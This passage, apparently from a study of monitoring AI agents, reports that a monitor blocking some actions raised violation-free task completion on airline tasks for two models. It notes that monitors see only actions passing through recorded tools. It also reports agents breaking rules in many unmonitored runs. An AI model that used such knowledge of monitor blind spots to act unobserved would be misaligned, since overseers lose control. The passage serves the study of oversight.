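The agents could still do their jobs when the monitor blocked some of their actions. On the airline tasks, adding the monitor raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. After a blocked action, the agent could check the plan for another way to proceed. Airline agents are easier to monitor than warehouse work in one respect, though, because everything an agent does to a booking goes through a tool that the monitor can record, while what people do to the trays does not.
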